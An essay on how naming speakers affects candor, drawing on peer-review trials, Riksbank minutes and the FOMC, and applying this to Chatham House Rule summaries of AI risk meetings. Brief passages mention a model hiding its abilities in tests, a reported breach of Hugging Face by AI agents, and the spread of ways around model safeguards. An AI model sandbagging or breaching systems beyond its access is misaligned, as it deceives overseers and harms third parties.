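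In a trial at a psychiatry journal, the editor first asked 322 reviewers whether they would sign their reviews, and 245 agreed. Those 245 then reviewed 408 manuscripts, with signing decided at random. Signed reviews were more courteous and of slightly higher quality. *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025), a survey of the research, lists three studies that link signing to better reviews, including this trial, and two that found no difference.

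The *BMJ* later tested the effect of a wider audience. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web* (Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) compared 471 reviews. The manuscript authors would see every review with the reviewer's name. About half of the reviewers learned, after agreeing to take part, that their signed review might also appear on the journal's website.

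The table compares the three trials, with the more open condition first in each cell. At the psychiatry journal, a favorable recommendation means any recommendation other than rejection.

| What signing or publishing changed | Quality, from 1 to 5 | Favorable recommendations | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors learn the name (*BMJ*) | 3.09 v 3.06 | 56% v 51% | About the same |
| Authors learn the name (psychiatry) | 3.35 v 3.14 | 82% v 67% | 123 v 99 minutes |
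| Public may read the signed review (*BMJ*) | 3.40 v 3.36 | 62% v 57% | 182 v 157 minutes |

All three differences at the psychiatry journal are statistically significant. At the *BMJ*, only the extra 25 minutes in the later trial is.

The fall in rejections at the psychiatry journal is the best evidence of lost candor in these trials. Reviewers recommended rejecting 33% of manuscripts when they were anonymous and 18% when they signed. Reviewers were randomly assigned to sign, so the two sets of manuscripts were presumably about equally good. Signed reviewers recommended acceptance without changes about as often as anonymous ones (25% against 24%), but they asked for revisions more often, which is an easy way to soften a verdict. They may instead have read more carefully and found more merit, but that would have to explain why nearly half of the rejections disappeared. The first *BMJ* trial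 is inconclusive because its estimate of five points has a range from −9 to +19, which includes both no effect and one as large as the psychiatry journal's.

The quality scores are less informative about candor. Editors scored such things as whether the reviewer discussed the paper's methods and backed up her comments, so a reviewer who left out her most serious doubt could still score well. Counting the errors reviewers find is a more direct test. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 221 people reviewed the same paper, and those assigned to sign their reviews were no better at finding its errors than those who stayed anonymous.

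The 2010 trial may understate the effect of a public audience. More than half of the 1,039 people approached declined, and van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge that those who remained may have been unusually careful and comfortable with publication. The refusal rate can't be compared with one for ordinary reviews, though, because people declined before learning which group they would be in. Most of those asked for a reason said they were busy or didn't reply. The journal also posted reviews only of papers it accepted, so reviewers who recommended rejection had less reason to expect readers.

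### Published reviews without names

The publisher Elsevier tried nearly the opposite arrangement at five journals, mostly from late 2014. The journals published the reviews of every accepted article but let each reviewer decide whether to be named. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior in five scholarly journals* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) analysed 18,525 reviews from before and during the trial.

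Once Bravo and colleagues controlled for a years-long decline in reviewers accepting invitations, publishing reviews had no significant overall effect on willingness to review, on recommendations or on the time reviewers took. The share of invited reviewers who agreed fell from 43.6% to 30.9%, but it also fell at five similar journals that did not publish reviews.

Reviewers with neither a professorship nor a doctorate did react. Relative to professors, their odds of giving a more favorable recommendation nearly doubled when reviews became public (an estimate of 0.64 in log odds). This resembles the pattern among FOMC newcomers, who have the most to prove. But these reviewers included people outside universities as well as junior researchers, and anonymous reviewers had little reputation at stake, so career concerns don't explain the result well.

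Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to be named, and they gave much more favorable recommendations than the rest. They chose after writing their reviews, so reviewers may have been more willing to sign favorable ones. The same problem affects a comparison cited in *The academic impact of Open Science*, which found that signed reviews were 15% longer at journals where signing was optional.

### Reviews and meetings

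Peer reviewers, like speakers at a meeting, have to decide whether to criticise someone who may hold it against them. But a reviewer writes alone, usually without knowing what the other reviewers think, and can delete a sentence before anyone sees it. Nobody interrupts her, and she doesn't try out half-formed ideas on colleagues. Studies of peer review therefore provide some evidence about whether disclosure makes people soften criticism, but almost none about whether it stops them thinking aloud.

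The audience also differs, because in two of the trials signing revealed the reviewer's name to the person whose work she was criticising. At a meeting, that person is often in the room, where a non-attribution rule offers no protection. The later *BMJ* trial is closer to the case of outside publicity, because the author knew the reviewer's name either way. However, it gave outsiders the content and the name together, while the Elsevier study gave them the content and mostly withheld the names. None of these studies randomised whether reviewers were named in reviews that the public would read anyway, which is the comparison needed to assess a non-attribution rule.

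### Names in the minutes of the Riksbank

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, made almost exactly this change in June 2007, although not as a randomized experiment. Its published minutes of monetary policy meetings had used phrases such as "one member considered", which it replaced with members' names. It published the minutes about ten days after each meeting, so members could expect an almost immediate reaction to what appeared under their names.

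Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee*, compared the minutes of 59 meetings before the change with 66 after it. They found that members put more effort into explaining their views, interacted less with each other, and referred more often to what they had said at earlier meetings. The minutes record about 18 contributions per meeting before the change and 14 after. The FOMC changed in broadly the same way, with members making longer statements and asking fewer questions. But in Sweden, outsiders were already reading about the discussion before the change, which suggests that names can change a meeting even when its content is already public.

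One weakness of this evidence is that the data come from the minutes, which are also what changed. Nobody published transcripts. Apel and colleagues note that the older minutes were written more as an account of the discussion, while in the later ones questions were quoted more directly, so they gave up counting questions. Once staff had to name each speaker, they may also have gathered a speaker's remarks into one long passage instead of splitting them up by subject, which could explain some of the fall in contributions. The older figure also includes joint statements by several members, though these were a minority.

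Only a few months earlier, in February 2007, the Riksbank had also begun to publish its own interest rate forecast, which gave members something new to discuss. The financial crisis followed, and the number of professors on the board changed. Apel and colleagues adjust for these things, but they had only one committee and one date to work with. Unlike the FOMC studies, they could not follow the same people across the change, because nobody knows who said what before June 2007.

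The board may have lost little when its members interacted less at the final meeting, provided that their preparatory discussions stayed as open as before. The six members had already discussed forecasts and policy options with staff and each other at preparatory meetings over the preceding weeks. In a confidential survey, current and former members said they very rarely changed their minds at the final meeting.

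### Sticking to an earlier opinion

When a published record names speakers, readers can compare what a member says today with what she said at the last meeting. Apel and colleagues call the resulting pressure a consistency effect. It could make members stubborn, or stop them from changing position without a good reason.

Martin Flodén, who left the Riksbank's board in 2024 after eleven years, thought the benefits of named minutes probably dominated because policy became more predictable. Lars Heikensten, a former governor, doubted that names affected how much effort members put into forming their views. Flodén had served only under named minutes and Heikensten only under anonymous ones, so neither could compare the two systems from experience. The economists Charles Goodhart and Jean-Charles Rochet, who evaluated Swedish monetary policy for 2005–2010, complained that the meetings had become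 "something of a spectator sport" and risked exaggerating splits, but they did not specifically blame the names.

Apel and colleagues use votes to tell stubbornness from better preparation. They reason that stubborn members would dissent more often and well-prepared members less often. The test is weak because a member who stubbornly sticks to the majority's view never dissents, and one who prepares carefully may find a good reason to disagree.

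A laboratory experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann gives some reason to doubt that names matter here. People who wrote down an initial estimate made less use of later information, and their final answers became less accurate. Showing the estimate to others did not make these effects worse. In the line-judging experiments, too, signing an answer made little difference once a person had written it down. But a central banker has more to lose from a visible change of mind than a subject who will never meet the experimenter again.

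### Rules at other central banks

Few central banks name speakers in their minutes. According to Apel and colleagues, the Czech National Bank began to do so in February 2020, and the Bank of England added individual members' statements in November 2025. No study has yet examined how these changes affected deliberation, and nearly all the research on real monetary policy committees concerns the FOMC in 1993.

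| Record | Names speakers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, minutes | Not in the discussion | About three weeks |
| Federal Reserve, transcripts | Yes | Five years |
| Riksbank, minutes | Since June 2007 | About five working days |
| Bank of England, members' statements in the minutes | Since November 2025 | Same day as the decision |
| Bank of England, transcripts of the second day | Yes | Eight years |

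The European Central Bank announced that it would release "accounts" of its policy meetings starting in 2015. That change can't isolate the effect of naming speakers either, because outsiders had previously seen no official record of the discussion.

Dissent can also change a lot while the disclosure rule stays the same. Apel and colleagues report that in September 2024 a Federal Reserve governor cast the first dissenting vote by a governor since 2005. In 2025, governors dissented more often than in any year since the late 1990s. Neither the minutes nor the five-year delay had changed. Comparisons of a committee before and after a new disclosure rule have to allow for swings of this size from other causes.

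### The Warsh review

The Bank of England's policy of publishing only the prepared part of its meetings came out of a 2014 review. In March of that year, the Bank confirmed to a parliamentary committee that it taped its Monetary Policy Committee's meetings to help write the minutes, then deleted the tapes. It asked Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, to review whether it should keep and publish transcripts.

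For *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (2014), Warsh listened to recordings of the committee's meetings and interviewed everyone who had served on it since 2007. He heard open debate on the first day and set positions on the second, as described earlier. He recommended publishing transcripts of the second day after five to ten years, and not recording or transcribing the first day at all.

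He did not want the first day's discussion to be hidden from outsiders, so he proposed that the minutes cover it in more detail, including which explanations members had considered and how much weight they gave to each. Outsiders would then learn the substance of the open debate quickly, without names, and could read the members' formal arguments in full much later.

The difference Warsh heard between the two days came from the format. It can't have come from disclosure, since the Bank was deleting both sets of tapes. This supports his view that publication would do less harm on the second day, when there was less free discussion to lose, but it doesn't show how much harm it would do on the first. He based his view of that harm on research about the FOMC and on his own judgment that the transcripts had contributed to weaker debate there. He joined the FOMC in 2006, more than 12 years after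 its members learned about the transcripts, so he had not seen the meetings held before they knew. He also thought greater deference to the chair had contributed to the weaker debate.

Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey's university, LSE, credits her research on the FOMC with helping Warsh resist calls to publish everything. Warsh disclosed that her husband, Andrew Bailey, was a deputy governor of the Bank of England. The evidence was therefore less independent of the Bank than it might appear, though this doesn't make her findings wrong.

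The Bank accepted Warsh's split between the two days. It also planned, from August 2015, to release its minutes on the day of the decision instead of two weeks later. Goodhart and the economists Barry Eichengreen and Petra Geraats criticized the same-day release, according to the Centre for Macroeconomics' survey of British economists about the reforms. One risk is that staff have to write most of the minutes before the committee has finished deciding, so an argument raised late has less chance of changing the decision or the text.

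Nobody can now measure how the reform affected candor on the first day, because the Bank destroyed the older recordings and, under Warsh's proposal, would make no new ones. A convener who protects a discussion by not recording it also loses the best way to check whether the protection worked.

### What an unattributed summary leaves out

Minutes are edited and shorter than the discussion they describe, so they may omit information that would help outsiders predict later decisions. *How Much Information Do Monetary Policy Committees Disclose?* (Apel, Blix Grimaldi and Hull, 2022) raises this possibility and investigates it by comparing how well the FOMC's minutes and transcripts predict policy.

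A related estimate suggests the omissions can be large. Fischer, McCaughrin and colleagues (2023) used language models to estimate how much better financial markets could have forecast interest rates if they had seen, in real time, the material the Federal Reserve withholds for five years. Most of the improvement would have come when the Federal Reserve was cutting rates. Around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, markets could have predicted up to 1.25 percentage points of additional cuts six months ahead.

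That figure overstates what the minutes leave out of the discussion. The withheld material includes the staff's forecasts as well as the transcripts, and investors might have learned a good deal from the forecasts alone. The calculation also uses what members said when they expected five years of privacy. If traders could have read the transcripts the same week, members would probably have said something else, and the forecasts would have been worse.

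A summary can convey doubt without naming anyone. SUERF's *Why do FOMC minutes move markets three weeks after the policy decision* describes the minutes released on August 17, 2022, which reported that many members saw a risk of raising rates more than necessary. Within half an hour of the release, two-year government bond yields fell by about 0.05 percentage points and share prices rose by 0.4%. Investors evidently learned something from the minutes without knowing which members were worried.

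Without names, outsiders could not learn whether the same people had been worried at the previous meeting, or whether those people were usually right. The Riksbank's staff gave a similar reason for adding names in 2007. They said that knowing how each member reasoned would help outsiders judge how that member would reason next time.

### Separating names, detail and delay

The best evidence about names comes from the Riksbank and the psychiatry journal. It suggests that people explain themselves more fully, have less back-and-forth and soften their verdicts when readers know who they are. The *BMJ* results are compatible with much smaller effects. No one has asked the same people for their private opinions, so we don't know how often a gentler verdict or a shorter exchange concealed a disagreement.

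The Elsevier study comes closest to testing the effect of detail, because outsiders went from seeing nothing to seeing the whole text, usually without a name. Reviewers in general barely reacted. But a verbatim, anonymous transcript may still do harm, because detail can reveal who spoke. When Apel and colleagues tried to identify the speakers in the Riksbank's anonymous minutes, they first tested their methods on later minutes whose speakers they knew. Standard software named the right member 60–65% of the time, and well over 80% with additional information about the text. They decided this was too inaccurate for research, but it might be accurate enough for a journalist or a rival. A full transcript would also contain more clues than minutes that staff had rewritten in their own style.

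Delay is the hardest to assess, because no committee in these studies changed only the delay. Discussion became more formal both at the FOMC, with a delay of five years, and at the Riksbank, with a delay of about ten days, so a long delay doesn't seem to remove the effect. The two committees are too different to show how much a long delay weakens the effect.

In theory, a delay of a few years only partly reduces a speaker's concern for her reputation. Suppose each year of delay reduces the weight she gives it by 10%. A reader in five years then counts for 59% as much as one today, a reader in eight years for 43%, and a reader in thirty years for 4%. The effect also depends on what she will be doing by then. External members of the Bank of England's committee serve for at most six years, so under the eight-year rule they have left before their first transcript appears. Under a five-year rule,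 someone who served the full six years would still be on the committee when the transcripts of her first meetings came out.

After a delay, readers can also often see whether a speaker was right, which gives her more reason to be honest, as with the company adviser in the earlier example. A long delay might therefore protect candor better than the discounting suggests. Researchers could begin to test this if a central bank lengthened its delay from five years to ten and kept the same rules on names and detail.

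## What the evidence implies for non-attribution rules at AI risk meetings

Organisers of AI risk meetings often publish a summary of the discussion without naming the speakers, and many adopt the Chatham House Rule to do so. No published study appears to have tested whether people speak more candidly under the Rule. Organisers therefore have to rely on evidence about central bankers, legislators, peer reviewers and students, who work under rather different conditions.

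### How AI meetings use the Rule

On December 4, 2025, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, held two closed-door sessions in London as part of its Athens Roundtable. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers the session on "red lines", meaning AI risks that governments should never permit. The 76 participants came from 16 countries and included people from governments, national AI safety institutes, universities, civil society and companies that develop the most advanced AI systems. The organisers applied the Rule but also transcribed the discussion, anonymised the transcript and analysed it with a software platform. They then published the ideas that had "gathered notable support", without claiming a consensus. The foreword states the Rule but gives no reason for it.

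Participants in such a session have to trust the organisers with a detailed record, because the Rule doesn't forbid recording. Most FOMC members learned only in 1993 that transcripts of their meetings had been kept for years.

The Forum for Cooperation on AI met on July 23, 2026, to discuss that summer's international AI summits. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) contains the briefing for participants and a summary of what they said. The summary attributes views to "several participants" or "one speaker" and doesn't list the attendees.

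In June 2026, people from government-associated AI policy organisations met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the International AI Safety Report. The meeting was held under the Rule, with a reporter in the room. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes two participants, a policy advisor and a policy advocate, without naming them. It names Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who oversaw the report, because the Rule did not cover his opening remarks.

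Smaller workshops do much the same. In December 2024, Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, co-hosted a closed-door workshop in Singapore on AI safety testing for over 20 specialists in AI technology and policy. The hosts published a summary under the Rule and noted that participants did not necessarily endorse all of it.

Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, give fuller reasons for the practice. They advised people organising unofficial meetings between American, Chinese and other AI experts to use the Rule, because it would make it easier to speak freely and because a good proposal might become controversial if outsiders knew who had made it. They based this advice on histories of similar events, handbooks on unofficial diplomacy and their own judgement. They acknowledged having limited experience of such dialogues, and they did not measure what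 anyone said.

One of the three, Fynn Heide, now runs the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These meetings put more emphasis on names. At the 2026 session in London, scientists drafted and signed a public declaration over three days. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the best-known participants and does not mention a non-attribution rule.

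Governments have published unattributed summaries too. After the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) included an unattributed suggestion that some frontier AI development might have to pause. An official or company executive might well have hesitated to have that suggestion published under her name.

### What carries over from other settings

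The Rule is most likely to help speakers who worry about what strangers will think of them. When the Riksbank added names to minutes that were already public, its members explained themselves more fully and interacted less. At the psychiatry journal, reviewers who had to sign their reviews recommended rejecting fewer manuscripts. If these effects work in reverse, an AI workshop that withholds names should get somewhat more interaction and somewhat blunter criticism. The trials at the *BMJ* suggest the difference could be too small to notice.

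The Rule should also reduce posturing. A company's policy director or a campaigner gains less from taking a hard line if the people she wants to impress never find out that she took it. But when she gets back, her employer can still ask what she said, so the Rule protects speakers less from an employer or a government that expects a report than from the general public. Guest and colleagues expect that close government ties may limit what participants from Chinese institutions can say, and a rule about attribution won't do much to change that.

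Unlike the FOMC, most AI workshops meet once and make no decisions. This probably makes conformity less of a problem, because there is no chair's proposal to go along with and no vote to arrange in advance. Few outsiders care what was said, so there may also be less outside pressure for the Rule to remove. Meetings that draft a joint statement are an exception, because participants have to agree on a text they will all sign, and outsiders will judge them by it.

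Another difference is that FOMC members expected outsiders to read their words only after five years, while a workshop participant may see hers in a news story the next day. If the story named her, her employer could react while she still worked there. This is a reason to expect names to matter more at an AI workshop than they did at the FOMC.

The Rule does not protect speakers from pressure by other people in the room. AI safety is a small field, so participants are likely to meet again as colleagues, reviewers, or job applicants, and some may be funders. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) consulted researchers and funders in ten countries about AI safety research, beginning with a roundtable in Paris, and quoted their contributions anonymously. Anonymous quotation would not protect a researcher who criticised a funder's priorities in front of that funder. On the FOMC, members who dissented lost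 influence with colleagues who had heard them, whether or not outsiders knew about the dissent.

The Rule also does not release anyone from a duty of confidentiality. If an AI developer's employee has promised not to discuss unreleased models, she breaks that promise by describing them at a workshop, even if nobody repeats what she said, and the Rule only makes her less likely to be caught. It may therefore be least useful to the employees who have the most to tell a risk meeting.

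The Rule may affect who comes more than what they say. At the *BMJ*, naming reviewers led some to decline to take part but made little difference to review quality. A safety researcher at an AI company might refuse to join a public panel but agree to attend a closed workshop. The discussion would then be franker even if no individual spoke differently. Guest and colleagues similarly argue for keeping the attendee list private, because some people take a political risk just by coming.

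### What unattributed discussion can cost

The FOMC evidence suggests that people may prepare less if outsiders won't judge them. But participants in a mixed workshop still have to prepare for experts whose views they may not know in advance, so non-attribution probably reduces preparation less at a workshop of strangers than at one where everyone knows what the host wants to hear.

Readers also can't question the source of an anonymous claim. At the Ottawa meeting, an advocate said they had learned on a recent trip to California that a number of people working on advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were "very concerned" about the speed of development and wanted middle-sized countries to step in. These views would be important if they were widespread, but readers can't find out how many people the advocate spoke to or how they were chosen. Colleagues at those companies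 who disagree don't know whom to answer.

Non-attribution also makes small errors harder to correct. In the July 2026 summary, one participant refers to a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by "OpenAI researchers testing prerelease models". This wording suggests that people broke in, but OpenAI's August 2026 technical report attributes the attack to the company's own AI agents. Readers can't tell whether the speaker or the note-taker was imprecise.

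The Rule also doesn't prevent dangerous technical details from spreading. Someone who learned at a meeting how to get around a model's safeguards could publish the method without breaking the Rule. Full confidentiality would not be enough either, because everyone present would still have learned the method. Guest and colleagues raise the related concern that safety meetings could spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems. They recommend adopting a separate guideline against sharing technical specifics, choosing participants who will follow it, and keeping the discussion conceptual.

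### Who could have said it?

Suppose 30 people attend a workshop, and two of them work for AI developers, one at company A and one at company B. Someone says that a developer caught a model hiding its abilities during internal tests. Another participant repeats this online that evening without naming anyone, as the Rule allows.

If only current employees could know about the tests, the post has two possible sources. If it also names company A, it has only one. By contrast, any of the 30 attendees could have said that developers spend too little on safety testing.

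The employee is a little safer if other participants might have heard about the tests from friends. Suppose that company A's managers consider their own employee 50 times as likely to be the source as any other single participant. If the post names the company, they should put the probability that she was the source at

$$\frac{50}{50 + 29} \approx 63\% .$$

If the post doesn't name the company and both developers' employees are equally suspect, each has a probability of 50/128, or about 39%.

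The remaining doubt would not reassure her much. If the managers' estimate is right, company A would blame the wrong person more than a third of the time. If she were wrongly blamed, she could deny having said it, but the other participants would break the Rule if they cleared her by naming the real speaker.

A private attendee list would make it harder for journalists to identify her, but company A knows whom it sent. Details that seem harmless can also help identify a speaker. BetaKit's reporter didn't name the advocate in Ottawa, but anyone who knew which of the speakers had recently been to California could make a good guess.

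The organisers could reword the remark in their summary as "participants were concerned that models may hide their abilities". This would protect the employee but leave out the most useful part, that someone had evidence from inside a company. Inviting more insiders would lose less information. With ten employees from five developers, a remark would have ten possible sources if it didn't name a company, but still only about two if it did.

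Organisers could leave out any remark that fewer than, say, five participants could have made. They would have to ask participants to do the same, because the Rule alone lets each person decide what to repeat.

### Four designs for the same workshop

The table compares four ways to run this workshop. The "employee" is the one from company A.

| Design | What outsiders learn | Who can link the employee to her view | Pressure in the room |
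|---|---|---|---|
| The Rule alone | Whatever participants repeat | Everyone present, and often her employer | Unchanged |
| The Rule plus anonymous polls | The same, plus a count of opinions | Nobody, for a poll answer, if the groups counted are large enough | Lower for poll answers |
| A summary that participants approve, with optional names | An edited account with some names | Everyone present, and outsiders if she approves a revealing detail | Unchanged |
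| One fully confidential session | Only that the session took place | Everyone present, and anyone they tell | Unchanged |

Of these additions, only polls make it easier to disagree inside the room. The organisers should run them before the discussion, because people who have committed to an answer conform less afterward. They also shouldn't break down the results by employer. Reporting that "neither of the two developers' employees thinks current tests are adequate" reveals both answers, and reporting that "one of the two" does still lets each employee work out the other's answer.

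A poll is a poor way to collect inside information. If the organisers ask whether a developer has found a model hiding its abilities, two people may know the answer while 28 guess, and the organisers couldn't tell the informed answers from the guesses. Polls work better for questions that everyone present can judge, such as whether a proposed safety standard is strict enough.

Approval lets speakers correct mistakes and remove details that would identify them. Fathom, a US nonprofit, used part of this design for its 2026 Ashby Workshops on AI. According to Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026), the organisers applied the Rule and published only quotes that speakers had explicitly agreed to share. Some claims then have a source willing to be quoted, and others stay anonymous.

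Optional names can expose the people who decline, though. If 25 of the 30 participants put their names to everything they said, any unnamed remark must come from the other five. The organisers can avoid this by asking for permission one remark at a time, so that even people who are happy to be named leave some remarks unsigned. They should also expect the signed remarks to be a biased sample. At the Elsevier journals, the few reviewers who chose to sign were much more favorable than the rest.

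The approval is meaningless unless participants also agree not to publish their own accounts first. The employee may have a further problem if her contract requires her to clear anything she publishes with company A, because the company's lawyers would then read the draft and learn what she had said.

A fully confidential session offers the best protection from outside readers, and it may be the only setting in which company A would let its employee discuss internal tests. But company A may worry more about company B than about the public, so the organisers might have to leave out company B's employee.

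A large group is also likely to leak. Suppose each of the other 29 participants has a 2% chance of telling an outsider what the employee said, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.98^{29}$, or about 44%. With nine other participants, it would be 17%. Organisers who want a confidential session should probably keep it small.

For this workshop, the easiest way to improve on the Rule is to hold a poll before each discussion. An approved summary is worth the extra work if the organisers want policymakers to rely on it. Because outsiders get nothing from a confidential session, I expect one to be worthwhile only if the employee has something specific to share and permission to share it.

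### Objections to closed meetings

Critics of closed AI meetings can point out that the public has a stake in the subject but can't see who is shaping it. Guest and colleagues accept part of this. They write that confidentiality "may reduce accountability in significant and harmful ways", and think it could do more harm than good at meetings between governments. They still favor it for unofficial meetings of experts. This distinction is reasonable, since officials use public power and experts at a workshop mostly don't.

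It is harder to apply when organisers want a workshop to influence policy. The Future Society helped launch a campaign for AI red lines in September 2025, less than three months before it hosted the session on them. It chose the participants and decided which of their ideas had enough support to publish. It fairly warns that the report doesn't represent a full consensus, but readers can't check whether a different organiser would have drawn the same list from the same discussion.

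Unattributed summaries can also hide industry's influence. Some participants in that session wanted strict limits on children's access to powerful AI systems, while others warned that broad restrictions could violate children's rights or stunt their learning. A reader would probably weigh that warning differently if it came from an AI company rather than a children's charity, but the report doesn't identify the source. The report also describes corporate lobbying as an obstacle to red lines, so industry's presence did not prevent criticism.

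Conveners can answer this objection in part by disclosing who paid and who came. Tanner and colleagues disclose that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft give unrestricted donations to the Brookings Institution, which published their summary. They say the donations did not influence the summary. Funding can damage a meeting's reputation even if it has no effect on the discussion. Guest and colleagues give the example of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control. The conferences seem to have lost credibility in the United States because much of their money came from Cyrus Eaton, who was seen as sympathetic to communism.

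A meeting can publish a list of participants without revealing who said what. American and Chinese delegates discussed the digital economy off the record in Beijing in October 2025, and the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists both delegations with the agreed text. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists dozens of people who attended one or both of the workshops behind it, but says they don't necessarily endorse its recommendations. In *Singapore Consensus 2026*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) name contributors and their employers but state that the contributors took part as individuals.

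An attendee list shows that industry was present, but not what its representatives argued for. Outsiders can also use it to look for the source of a leak. Guest and colleagues suggest announcing only some of the names. This could protect a nervous participant, though critics would wonder who else attended.

A convener could instead publish how many participants have each kind of interest. Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026) analyse a version of this idea in *Anonymous Accountability*. In their model, members of an expert panel separately file named assessments of a risk. Each member has a tie, such as industry funding, that makes one answer easier to give. An auditor then publishes either every member's tie, only the number of members whose ties favour each answer, or nothing about ties.

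If readers know that a member takes industry money, they give less weight to her pro-industry answer, but they also excuse it as predictable, so she loses little by giving it. If they know only how many members have such ties, they can still allow for the panel's overall leaning, but they can't excuse her individually. In a large panel whose members almost always follow their ties, the reputational reward for going against one's tie at first grows four times as fast under secrecy as under full naming, and five times as fast when only the count is disclosed. For the same set of assessments, readers also learn as much about the risk from the count as they would from full naming.

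These results don't apply directly to a workshop, because the panel members never talk to each other and their assessments are attributed by name. The idea also fails if readers can work out each person's tie from her public affiliation, which is usually easy at AI meetings. No data exist to test it. But readers would learn more from even a simple count, such as "two of 30 participants work for AI developers", than from most unattributed summaries, and the count alone would identify nobody.

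### A test that conveners could run

Conveners could find out whether the Rule works by randomly assigning it to some sessions. Suppose a 30-person workshop splits into three groups of ten, and each group discusses four proposals in turn, giving 12 sessions. The conveners could hold six under the Rule and publish a summary naming the speakers for the other six, balancing the random assignment so that each proposal is discussed under both conditions.

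Participants would have to agree to both conditions before the workshop, or those who dislike being named could avoid the named sessions. Just before each session, they would learn which condition applied. The organisers would then have to publish the names as promised, because the threat of being named would have no effect if participants didn't believe it.

Before each discussion, every participant writes her most serious doubt about the proposal on an unsigned card, which she keeps. Afterward she marks whether she raised it, and if not, why not. The card offers four reasons:

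- somebody else raised it;
- there wasn't time, or she changed her mind;
- she didn't want people in the room to know;
- she didn't want people outside to know.

She then drops the card in a box labelled with the session number. The organisers can calculate what share of privately held doubts people voiced under each condition, without recording anyone or learning who had which doubt. Participants might claim to have spoken up when they hadn't, so an observer should also count the doubts raised in each session.

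One workshop would be too small. Suppose that participants voice 40% of their doubts when the summary names them and 60% under the Rule. If every card were independent, the number needed in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level would be

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.4)^2} \approx 94 .$$

But people in the same session influence each other. If the correlation between their cards is 0.1, conveners using groups of ten need $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$ times as many cards, or about 179 per condition. That is roughly 36 sessions in all, so three workshops of this kind would be enough to detect a 20-point difference. To detect a 10-point difference, conveners would need about four times as many workshops and would probably have to pool their results.

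The test should also measure the Rule's drawbacks, since people might voice more doubts under it but also make more false claims. An expert who doesn't know which sessions used the Rule could check a sample of factual claims from each.

The experiment would not measure any effect on attendance, because everyone in it has already agreed to come. Conveners could study that separately by randomly varying whether the invitation promises anonymity, as long as they keep whichever promise they make. In the experiment itself, they couldn't ethically name speakers in a session where someone might lose her job for telling the truth, so the results would come from less sensitive topics and might understate how much the Rule helps on the most sensitive ones.

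The reasons on the cards would show whether the Rule works as its supporters claim. If it does, fewer participants should say they kept quiet because of people outside when the Rule applies. If as many participants say they kept quiet because of people in the room as without it, the convener should next change who is invited or how they can respond, because a stricter rule about names won't help the participants who kept quiet for that reason.
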